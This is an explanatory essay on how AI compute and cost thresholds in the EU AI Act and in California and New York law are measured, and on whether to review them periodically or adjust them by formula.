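# Keeping AI Compute and Cost Thresholds Current: Review Cycles and Regulatory Stability

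## What compute and cost thresholds are

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which legal duties apply or a legal presumption arises. Lawmakers use it to single out the largest models. Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California and New York set it at 10^26. A cost threshold is the amount of development spending above which legal duties apply.

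Companies above the threshold in California's frontier-model law must publish a report with every new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, while those even slightly below it have no duties under the law. People disagree about how often to revise such thresholds, and much of the disagreement depends on what the thresholds measure.

### Counting the operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. During training, a computer runs the model over an enormous amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The total can reach 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so they also cover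 whole-number arithmetic. Most training today uses floating-point arithmetic, but that could change, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*.

This total is different from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of one NVIDIA A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations would take over half a million of these chips running at top speed for a week, or fewer chips for longer.

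Developers can estimate the total before training starts, from two facts about the model:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses each time it processes a token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains where the six comes from. Running a token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The distinction between active and total parameters matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token.

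*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, treats this as the standard approximation and applies it to a range of small open models. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes out at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the European threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good larger example because Meta published so much about it. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, so each token requires 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 trillion, operations. Training on about 15.6 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta gives the same figure as its training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

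The short formula leaves out the computation needed to relate the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues compared the formula's result for Llama with a detailed calculation that includes it. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used passages of 131,000. The detailed total is 4.06 × 10^25, a difference they put at about 6%. Both totals are well over the European threshold and well under the American one, so the error would matter only for a model almost exactly at a threshold.

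The other way to count operations is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of training, and the share of top speed the chips actually achieved, which is usually between 20% and 60% for language models. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a top speed of close to 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of top speed (a figure chosen for illustration), that cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations and about 177 days to perform 10^26.

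This second method doesn't require knowledge of the model's design, so it is easier for an outsider to check. In 23 cases where both methods were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the answers differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is much larger than 6%, but still small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Deciding which activities to include in the total, such as fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, is a separate and harder question.

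### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators care about harm, but nobody can measure how much harm a model might do before the model exists. They can estimate compute much earlier, because a developer that books thousands of chips for months has to know roughly how many operations it is paying for. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold.

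Evidence of compute use also exists outside the company. Cloud providers know how many chips a customer used and for how long, so they can in principle confirm a developer's figure without seeing the model. But Erben and colleagues also note that the legal authority to get this data from cloud providers is unclear under the EU Act, and that there is no standard method of measurement.

A high compute threshold also spares universities and small firms without a written exemption, because large training runs are expensive. Supporters of SB 53, California's current law, told the California Legislature that companies training models with more than 10^26 operations were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's full text of the statute, lists factors officials must weigh when they recommend changes to its definitions. Compute does well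 on three of them: whether a developer can tell early that the law covers it, whether it can tell simply, and whether someone else can verify the answer.

Training compute is linked more loosely to capability. Researchers have found that a model's error at predicting the next token falls in a regular way as training compute increases, a relationship known as a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models that clearly show this pattern. A model's abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its developers saw almost no arithmetic ability in the smaller versions, then a jump at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

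A little extra training can also change a model a great deal. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Heim and Koessler report estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Two models with the same compute count can therefore differ a lot in what they can do. How dangerous they are also depends on who uses them and how well society can cope.

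For this reason, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an "initial filter". A model that crosses the threshold should be examined, and tests of the model itself should then determine which safeguards it needs. Developers should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes much the same position, and Erben and colleagues call compute the best proxy available before release. Heim is an author of both *Training Compute Thresholds* studies, so their agreement counts for a bit less than it seems to. Because a model above 10^26 may be harmless and one below it may be dangerous, regulators should use the threshold only to decide which models to examine first.

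Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in that class, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### The numbers in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first government measure to use a compute threshold. In 2024, California's legislature took up SB 1047, a bill that combined compute with cost, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. A year later the state enacted SB 53, which has no cost test. New York's RAISE Act originally had different definitions, but the amended text from the New York State Senate matches California's almost word for word.

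| Measure | Threshold | Legal effect above it | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Applies since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act; Erben and colleagues |
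| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Developers had to tell the federal government about training plans, security measures and safety-test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Heim and Koessler |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | The model would have become a "covered model", subject to the bill's safety duties | Governor Newsom vetoed it; it never became law | California Assembly |
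| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All frontier developers publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large ones also publish and follow a safety framework and report their assessments of catastrophic risk | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same two levels of duty. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay towards the cost of oversight | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |

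The European threshold is backed by the largest penalties. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 but left the 10^25 threshold in Article 51 unchanged. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists longer deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and simpler rules on scope.

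The European Commission's guidelines also use a figure of 10^23 to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, as The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* describes. Exceeding 10^23 does not trigger the systemic-risk duties.

The dollar figures measure different things. The $100 million in SB 1047 was a threshold for the cost of training a single model, which the developer was to calculate from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The bill covered a model only if it exceeded both this cost and 10^26 operations, so coverage depended partly on the price of computing. At exactly 10^26 operations, $100 million comes to one dollar per 10^18 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. On those assumptions, if the rental price fell below about $1.44 an hour,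 a model just over the compute threshold would have cost less than $100 million and would not have been covered.

New York's first version also had a cost threshold, but it applied to the developer's total compute costs, which had to exceed $100 million, according to law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendment replaced that threshold with the $500 million revenue figure, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. None of the three surviving laws now has a cost threshold.

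A revenue threshold measures the size of a business. In both states it covers the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates from all sources in the previous calendar year. A start-up that raised $2 billion from investors, spent half of it on one training run and had hardly any sales would have only the lighter duties, even though the run cost ten times as much as a $100 million cost threshold. A retailer with billions in sales would have the heavier duties from its first model above 10^26. A company of any size that stays under 10^26 is outside both laws, whatever its revenue.

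A figure like 10^26 stays fixed unless someone changes it, but the models it covers change for two reasons. Developers keep making their training runs larger, so more models exceed the threshold. Researchers also keep finding better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so models as capable as the ones the drafters had in mind can fall below it.

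## The case for reviewing thresholds every three to six months

Both changes are fast, so some researchers want regulators to reconsider their thresholds every few months. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for counting the compute and money that go into a model. The seventh is that regulators should regularly update both their thresholds and their accounting standards, the rules that determine which activities count towards the total. They give quarterly and semiannual reviews as examples.

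Casper and colleagues argue for regular reviews in three sentences, fewer than they give any of their other six principles, which cover what to count and how to report it. They say that AI is developing rapidly and nobody can be sure how larger training runs and more efficient methods will change what developers need to spend, so regulators must keep revisiting the rules to keep them well targeted. They don't explain why they chose three to six months or say how high a threshold should be, and they weren't writing about any particular law. The best source for a detailed design is the study that Erben and colleagues wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

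### Why a law needs updating at all

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published the comments, but they speak only for themselves. They expect a law with no updating mechanism to stop covering the models its drafters had in mind, possibly soon. They also expect legislators to leave the mechanism out unless somebody pushes for it, and cite SB 1047 as an example because its final text allowed adjustments only for inflation.

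Arnold and Bernardo point out that an ageing threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time. A threshold of 10^25 operations could still cover a harmless model from 2023 but miss a far more capable one that a developer trained this year with 8 × 10^24, perhaps by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, comparing AI thresholds to export controls, where a government may still be restricting an item that anyone can buy on the open market.

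Heim and Koessler find a further reason in the text of the EU AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, without specifying a date. They reason that if lawmakers had meant the best models of 2024, the Act would say so for the sake of legal certainty. On this reading, the 10^25 threshold has to change because it is a proxy for the most advanced models, which keep changing. Heim and Koessler say only that the provision "arguably" means this, but it is a natural reading.

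Legislators have reasons for leaving updating out. Companies dislike surprises, and an agency free to change the thresholds might stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots. The agency might also know too little to choose a sensible number. Arnold and Bernardo think careful drafting can address these concerns. Reviews can happen at predictable times. A purpose clause can limit future changes to, say, the most advanced models in at least one field. The law can name a competent body to do the updating and give it enough staff to also act between scheduled reviews. Arnold and Bernardo don't say how far apart the reviews should be.

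### How far a threshold drifts between reviews

The case for reviewing thresholds every few months instead of every few years rests mostly on how fast training compute grows. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At a steady rate, that means compute grows by a factor of 2 to 2.2 in six months and about 1.4 to 1.5 in three.

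Published suggestions for the review interval vary a lot. Heim and Koessler want regulators to examine the threshold "at least every couple of months". Sastry and colleagues ask for a review at least once a year. That is more often than in the model they cite, the American programme for controlling dangerous pathogens and toxins, where the law requires a review every two years. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by rule, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). PolicyRisk reports that the bill would require reviews at least every two years.

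| Time between reviews | Growth of the largest training runs in that time | Who suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | About 1.3-fold | Heim and Koessler, as the longest gap |
| 3 months | 1.4- to 1.5-fold | Casper and colleagues |
| 6 months | 2- to 2.2-fold | Casper and colleagues; Erben and colleagues |
| 1 year | 4- to 5-fold | Sastry and colleagues, as the longest gap |
| 2 years | 16- to 25-fold | The FRONTIER Act, as the longest gap |

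In two years, the compute used in the largest training runs grows by more than the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds. But the two standard ways of counting a model's compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, or roughly three months of growth, so regulators who adjusted the threshold much more often than quarterly would be correcting for drift smaller than their measurement error. Reviewing it every three to six months is therefore sensible if the aim is to keep pace with the largest training runs.

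But none of these researchers calculated a best interval. Heim is an author of three of the works in the table, which between them recommend reviews every couple of months, every six months and every year. Two of the three carry a note that their authors needn't agree with every claim. Casper and colleagues thank both Heim and Erben for discussions. These are judgement calls by a small circle of people, so their broad agreement that reviews should be frequent is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be.

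Erben and colleagues also cite their own experience, admitting that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after the main training run, and they doubt they would have predicted such a large shift. The shift matters even more for accounting standards than for the threshold number, since a regulator who counted only the main run would have missed about a fifth of the total.

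### What the JRC study proposes

Erben and colleagues recommend setting the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Regulators could instead try to track a fixed level of capability, but they would have to repeatedly re-estimate how much compute that level requires. A small group of rich companies trains nearly all of the most advanced models, and a regulator has limited staff who can evaluate them properly. The exact number of models should depend on a study of the market and on the regulator's capacity.

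They suggest that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year, with advice from technical experts, and look at three kinds of evidence.

A review would start by counting the models above the current threshold, which is difficult. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, plus 22 more that it couldn't rule out. For many of them, it had to estimate compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. European regulators should get a more accurate count because providers have to notify them of such models.

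Reviewers would then consider how much more capable recent models have become, along with the results of the regulator's own evaluations. If models above the threshold repeatedly turn out to pose minimal risk, Erben and colleagues take that as a sign that the threshold is too low.

The last input, evidence on algorithmic efficiency, is the weakest. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over a six-month review cycle, that is a fall of 1.7-fold to 7.7-fold, a range too wide to be much use to a reviewer. Erben and colleagues suggest that authorities fund their own ablation studies, which remove or replace one training technique at a time to measure its contribution, but acknowledge that these are prohibitively expensive at the scale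 of the largest models.

Erben and colleagues wouldn't automatically lower the threshold even if there were strong evidence of greater efficiency, because a lower threshold would also cover smaller developers and many older models. They would use other regulatory tools first and lower it only as a last resort. This approach is easier to accept because the Commission can place an individual model in the systemic-risk class, so it can still act on a dangerous model that the threshold misses.

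### The advice to move to 10^26

For the EU, they recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They argue that the lower threshold would cover too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at dates between August 2025 and August 2026 are extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007.

A regulator who wanted to cover 10 to 20 models in mid-2025 would have needed a threshold between 10^25 and 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the totals in April 2025 at about 30 models above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26. Epoch AI's slightly later list of 33 models has only two with estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although it gives no estimate for eight others. Moving the threshold to 10^26 therefore made sense only for the near future.

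Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. If the count tripled steadily over 2026, it would pass 20 in August, so the recommended threshold would have matched the recommended target for less than eight months.

In one version of their forecast, Kumar and Manning have 7 models above 10^26 at the end of 2025 and 21 a year later. The count also triples here, so it again takes under eight months to go from 10 to 20, this time from roughly late April to mid-December 2026. The two forecasts use the same Epoch AI database, so they aren't independent evidence. Still, they show why a regulator with this target would want to review the threshold every six months. The threshold goes out of date in well under a year, and forecasters can't say exactly when. An annual review could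 fall just before the count reached 10, and the next might not come until it had passed 20.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission hadn't committed to any update by April 2026. Applying the JRC method again now might well produce a number above 10^26.

### One cycle as a calendar

Erben and colleagues say that regulators who review a threshold every six months must allow for about two-fold growth in training compute, so that the threshold still works at the end of the period. They don't give a timetable, so the one below is hypothetical. It assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every six months.

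| Date | What regulators do | Largest training runs (1 January = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Close the evidence for this review: notifications, evaluation results, efficiency studies | 1 |
| 1 February | Publish a draft and consult developers and outside experts | 1.1 |
| 1 April | Announce the decision, the reasons for it and a projected range for the following period | 1.4 |
| 1 July | Apply the new threshold, and close the evidence for the next review | 2 |
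| 31 December | Apply this threshold for the last day | 4 |

Suppose a threshold of 10^26 would have covered 15 models on 1 January, and training runs of all sizes grow at the same rate, so that the threshold that covers 15 models is 2 × 10^26 on the day the new number takes effect and 4 × 10^26 on the day it expires. Regulators have to choose one number for the whole period. A threshold of 2 × 10^26 would cover too many models by the autumn, while 4 × 10^26 would cover too few until the end. The geometric mean of the two, about 2.8 × 10^26, is never wrong by more than a factor of about 1.4.

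The calendar also shows that the two-fold allowance is too small. The allowance covers growth during the six months in which the threshold applies, but the evidence is already six months old when that period begins. By the end of the period, training runs are four times as large as they were when the reviewers stopped counting. Regulators could shorten the delay by consulting faster or giving less notice. There is a limit to this in the EU, because the Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act and has to give Parliament and the Council time to object.

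Developers would get some warning. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run takes two to six months, so a company that started a four-month run on 1 May would finish while a threshold announced in April was in force. For later runs, they suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range based on the growth trend. In this example, the range for the following January to June would be about 5.6 × 10^26 to 6.3 × 10^26.

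Erben and colleagues note that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, and they would allow emergency changes outside the schedule. If a laboratory announced in May that it had matched the best models with a tenth of the compute, regulators could call a review at once instead of waiting until July. They might still leave the threshold alone and use the Commission's power over individual models, which would avoid regulating every older model of the same size.

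### Scheduled reviews or a permanent body

The JRC study's executive summary recommends the twice-yearly reviews, but the body of the study favours a different approach. There, Erben and colleagues compare scheduled reviews with a threshold that adjusts by formula and with continuous assessment by a dedicated regulatory body. They "gravitate towards" continuous assessment, though they call this recommendation tentative.

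Their main reason is that a review on a fixed date captures the field only at that moment. Staff who follow the field all year can notice a trend between reviews, such as developers moving compute from the main training run to later stages, and act on it without waiting. A permanent team also builds up expertise and keeps its contacts with technical people in the companies, whereas a committee that meets twice a year has to catch up each time. Erben and colleagues add that a permanent body would find it easier to work with its counterparts abroad, which would help stop developers from seeking out the countries with the weakest rules.

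Frequent reviews would create uncertainty, because a company could learn at almost any time that the threshold had changed and its model now needed an assessment. Erben and colleagues think the benefits "likely outweigh" this drawback, but they don't try to measure either. Some of their suggestions would reduce the uncertainty, especially a minimum period between changes.

The two recommendations are more compatible than they first appear. Elsewhere in the summary, Erben and colleagues describe regular reviews that include ongoing assessment by an expert body, which can call an extra review in response to events. Under that plan, the experts monitor developments continuously, and the regulator has to make a public decision twice a year.

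The EU now has part of what such frequent reviews would require. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission says its members' expertise includes compute measurement. But the panel only advises, so the Commission's AI Office would have to count models and prepare a new threshold.

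### A duty to review is not a duty to change

Frequent review sounds more disruptive than it needs to be, partly because people use "update" to mean both changing a threshold and checking whether it needs to change. For example, Casper and colleagues call for regular updates in their seventh principle, which would mean a new number each time, but in explaining it they ask regulators only to "revisit and curate" the standards. Heim and Koessler more clearly propose examining every couple of months *whether* the threshold needs to change.

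A duty to review the threshold is easier to defend than a duty to change it. If regulators had to change the number twice a year, they would have to do so even when the evidence was weak, as it usually is for efficiency. With a duty to review, they could publish their findings and leave the number where it is. A law could also require a review every six months but forbid more than one change a year except in an emergency.

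The United States once reviewed its limits on computer exports every six months. It restricted sales of computers above a set speed, and ordinary machines kept catching up with the limit. In July 1999, Clinton (1999) told his national security and economic advisers to send him recommendations every six months. The following February, in Clinton's *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* (2000), he described their task as reviewing the technology and recommending adjustments "if warranted". But a 1997 law required congressional approval and a six-month wait for the increase he had announced in July 1999, so the next review was due before the increase could take effect.

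The reviews did not keep the measure itself from becoming outdated. According to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, by January 2001 the Clinton administration regarded restrictions on hardware exports as increasingly ineffective, and the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had called the speed-based controls outdated. Reviewers who consider only how high to set a threshold can keep adjusting it long after it has stopped being useful. Sastry and colleagues want reviewers to ask also whether the controls are achieving their goals.

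Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no date by which the Commission must decide whether a change is necessary. If the Commission had to review the threshold every six months, it would have to publish its count of models and its evaluation results each time, and then either raise the 10^25 threshold or explain why it was keeping it.

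## The case for thresholds that adjust by formula

Regulators who review a threshold every six months still base each new number on evidence that is months old, and companies can lobby them at every review. Legislators could instead write a formula into the law that calculates the number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10^26. A formula updates the value without changing which quantity is measured.

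Heim and Koessler distinguish between fixed values, which regulators update, and dynamic values, which change automatically according to a rule. The EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order both used fixed values. Heim and Koessler mention dynamic values only briefly, and they think regulators would need the power to change even a dynamic threshold as they learn more about which models are risky.

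### Four possible formulas

The simplest formula ties the threshold to the largest training run so far:

T = M / 10

T is the threshold and M is the training compute of the largest known run. Heim and Koessler give a tenfold gap between T and M as an example, as do Erben and colleagues. Because M is a record, it never falls, so the threshold can only rise.

A second formula covers the N models trained with the most compute in a given period, so the threshold is the amount the Nth-largest model used. Erben and colleagues treat covering the top N models as a target for the people choosing the number, but a law could state the formula directly. Developers would find this hard to apply because they would need to know what everyone else is training. A model that ranks fifth in March could rank twentieth by December. The law would also have to define a single model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3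 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. If a regulator counted every such variant separately, two or three companies could fill the whole list.

Legislators could also publish a growth rate in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend in frontier training compute, which would be more robust than following a single run. Epoch AI puts that trend at roughly fivefold a year for language models since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. A threshold that started at 5 × 10^25 and grew fivefold a year would rise by about 14% a month, reaching 2.5 × 10^26 after one year and 1.25 × 10^27 after two. Developers could calculate it years ahead, and no company's announcement would change it. But if legislators picked the wrong rate, the error would compound. After three years, a threshold growing sixfold a year would be more than three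 times as high as one growing fourfold.

The obvious formula for a cost threshold is a price index, and the choice of index matters a great deal. If a law indexed SB 1047's $100 million threshold to consumer prices, and prices rose 3% a year, the threshold would be about $116 million after five years. Epoch AI estimates that spending on hardware for the largest training run has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, spending would grow about 243-fold in five years. Indexing the threshold to consumer prices would therefore hardly slow the growth in the number of models above it.

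Indexing a $100 million cost threshold to computing prices would instead make it a fixed compute threshold expressed in dollars. If the price of an operation halved, the threshold would fall to $50 million, which would buy as many operations as $100 million did before.

### When a rival finishes a larger run

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the one-tenth formula, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. Suppose a developer is partway through a run that will use 8 × 10^25, and has notified the regulator and started preparing its evaluations. Then a rival completes a run of 10^27, and the threshold doubles to 10^26. The developer is now 20% below the threshold and has no duties, although its model has not changed.

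| Rule | Threshold before the rival's run | Threshold after it | Does the law cover the 8 × 10^25 model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the EU's number | 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes, throughout |
| One tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Yes, then no |
| Fixed at California's number | 10^26 | 10^26 | No, at no point |

The middle row would satisfy a legislator who wants the law to follow the most advanced models, but not one who worries about what a model of that size can do, because the model is still as capable as it was before the rival finished.

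Identical models can also face different duties depending on when their training ends. If the rival announced its run on 1 March and the new threshold applied 30 days later, a developer that finished on 20 March would have the full set of duties, while one that finished an identical model on 10 April would have none. Legislators could avoid this by fixing each model's threshold on the day its training starts. Developers would then know their duties before they spent the money, though the law would cover a few models for somewhat longer.

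A single very large run could do more damage. If the rival's run used 5.5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5.5 × 10^26 and exclude even Grok 4. The law might then cover only one model in the world. A formula based on the median of the five largest runs would be much harder for one company to move.

### What a formula does better than a review

In the example, the threshold moved within a month of the rival's announcement. Regulators on the six-month calendar described earlier would have taken six months to a year to respond to the same news.

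A formula also gives companies less to lobby about, because it leaves the regulator much less discretion. Whenever a regulator picks a threshold, it decides which companies have to comply, and those companies have a reason to argue for a higher number. With a formula, most of that argument happens once, when the legislature passes the law, though companies would probably still do some lobbying over how to measure the largest training run.

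The number of models above the threshold should be steadier too, which helps a regulator with a fixed number of staff. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028 to be within a factor of ten of the largest training run, while the number above any fixed threshold grows faster every year. That estimate falls within the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommend covering, although its margin of error runs from 6 to 35.

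### Planning, disclosure and secrecy

Erben and colleagues call formulas and regular reviews "complementary" in their summary, but in the body of their study they raise three objections to formulas. The weakest seems to be that developers would find it harder to plan, at least for the one-tenth formula. Since the threshold can only rise, a developer can lose duties partway through a run but can't acquire them. It might waste money preparing for evaluations that it turns out not to need, but that is much less disruptive than taking on new duties mid-run. A published growth rate would remove even the uncertainty about which evaluations will be needed.

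They also expect leading companies to disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. A company with one model at 10^27 and several at 8 × 10^25 could free the smaller ones from regulation by announcing the large one. A company whose competitors were at 8 × 10^25 might instead say nothing, to keep them paying for compliance. Regulators could guard against false claims by ignoring any run that a developer hadn't documented, but they couldn't easily make a company reveal a run early.

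Secrecy makes the threshold uncertain even when no developer is acting strategically. Developers disclosed so little about several leading models that Epoch AI had to estimate their training compute. If the estimate for the largest run could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the true threshold in the example could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26, and the developer at 8 × 10^25 couldn't tell whether the law covered it.

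In July 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run. At five-fold annual growth, someone should have completed a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, companies may not have disclosed larger runs, or Epoch AI may not have updated the page. In any of these cases, a threshold tied to the largest known run would have stayed the same for a year.

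Providers' notifications to the European Commission would fill some of these gaps. But as Kumar and Manning point out, the EU's rules wouldn't cover models released only elsewhere, for example in China. A threshold calculated from confidential notifications could also reveal what they contain. If the Commission published a threshold of 10^26 under the one-tenth formula, anybody could multiply by ten and learn the size of the largest run, which its developer may regard as a trade secret.

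### When the better model uses less compute

Erben and colleagues consider the most critical objection to be that the formula may account too little for algorithmic efficiency. If one company doubles the size of the largest run while another learns to get the same results with a tenth of the compute, the threshold doubles and the second company's model may fall below it.

Something close to this happened in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February and the better GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, though the exact figures are uncertain. That would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Training compute had grown roughly 100-fold with each earlier generation, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have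 needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, the main training run, had the pattern continued.

OpenAI had found that it could get more from post-training, the stage after the main pre-training run, in which developers teach a model to reason through problems. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer could get the same performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training.

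At a constant price per operation, the cheaper model in this illustration uses about 11% as much compute as the more expensive one. A one-tenth formula would barely cover the cheaper model even if the more expensive one held the compute record, and a competitor's training run just 10% larger than that record would put the cheaper model below the threshold. GPT-5 itself wouldn't have lowered the threshold, because a new model changes the record only if it is the largest.

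Epoch AI thought this reversal would be temporary. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and didn't have the time, data or spare compute to apply the new methods to a larger model, so Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. But it described a longer-lasting gap between the largest models and the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while compute for the largest runs grew five-fold a year. On that trend, the largest run would pass 30 times GPT-4's compute in a little over two years, and a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run's compute would then exclude a leading model that used three times as much as GPT-4.

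A formula can avoid this by tracking model performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. GPT-5 would easily have met either definition. But a developer can't be sure how well a model will do on tests before training it, so these definitions don't provide the early warning that makes compute thresholds attractive.

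### Indexing merger thresholds

The United States has used a formula to adjust its merger notification threshold for two decades. Companies planning a merger or acquisition above the threshold must notify the government and wait before completing it. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets the basic threshold at $50 million and adjusts it each year by the change in gross national product since the year ending in September 2003. Congress added the formula in 2000.

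The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, calculates and publishes the adjusted threshold. Its *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) puts the threshold, originally $50 million, at $133.9 million. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) gives the previous year's figure as $126.4 million, so the increase was about 6%.

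Several details of the merger rules would work well in an AI law. New merger thresholds take effect 30 days after publication, which gives companies some notice. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the threshold in force on the day a deal closes applies, even if the companies filed earlier. The equivalent for AI would be the day training ends, though using the day it starts would give developers more certainty. The merger rules also attach the words "as adjusted" to their dollar figures, so that related thresholds move together without separate amendments.

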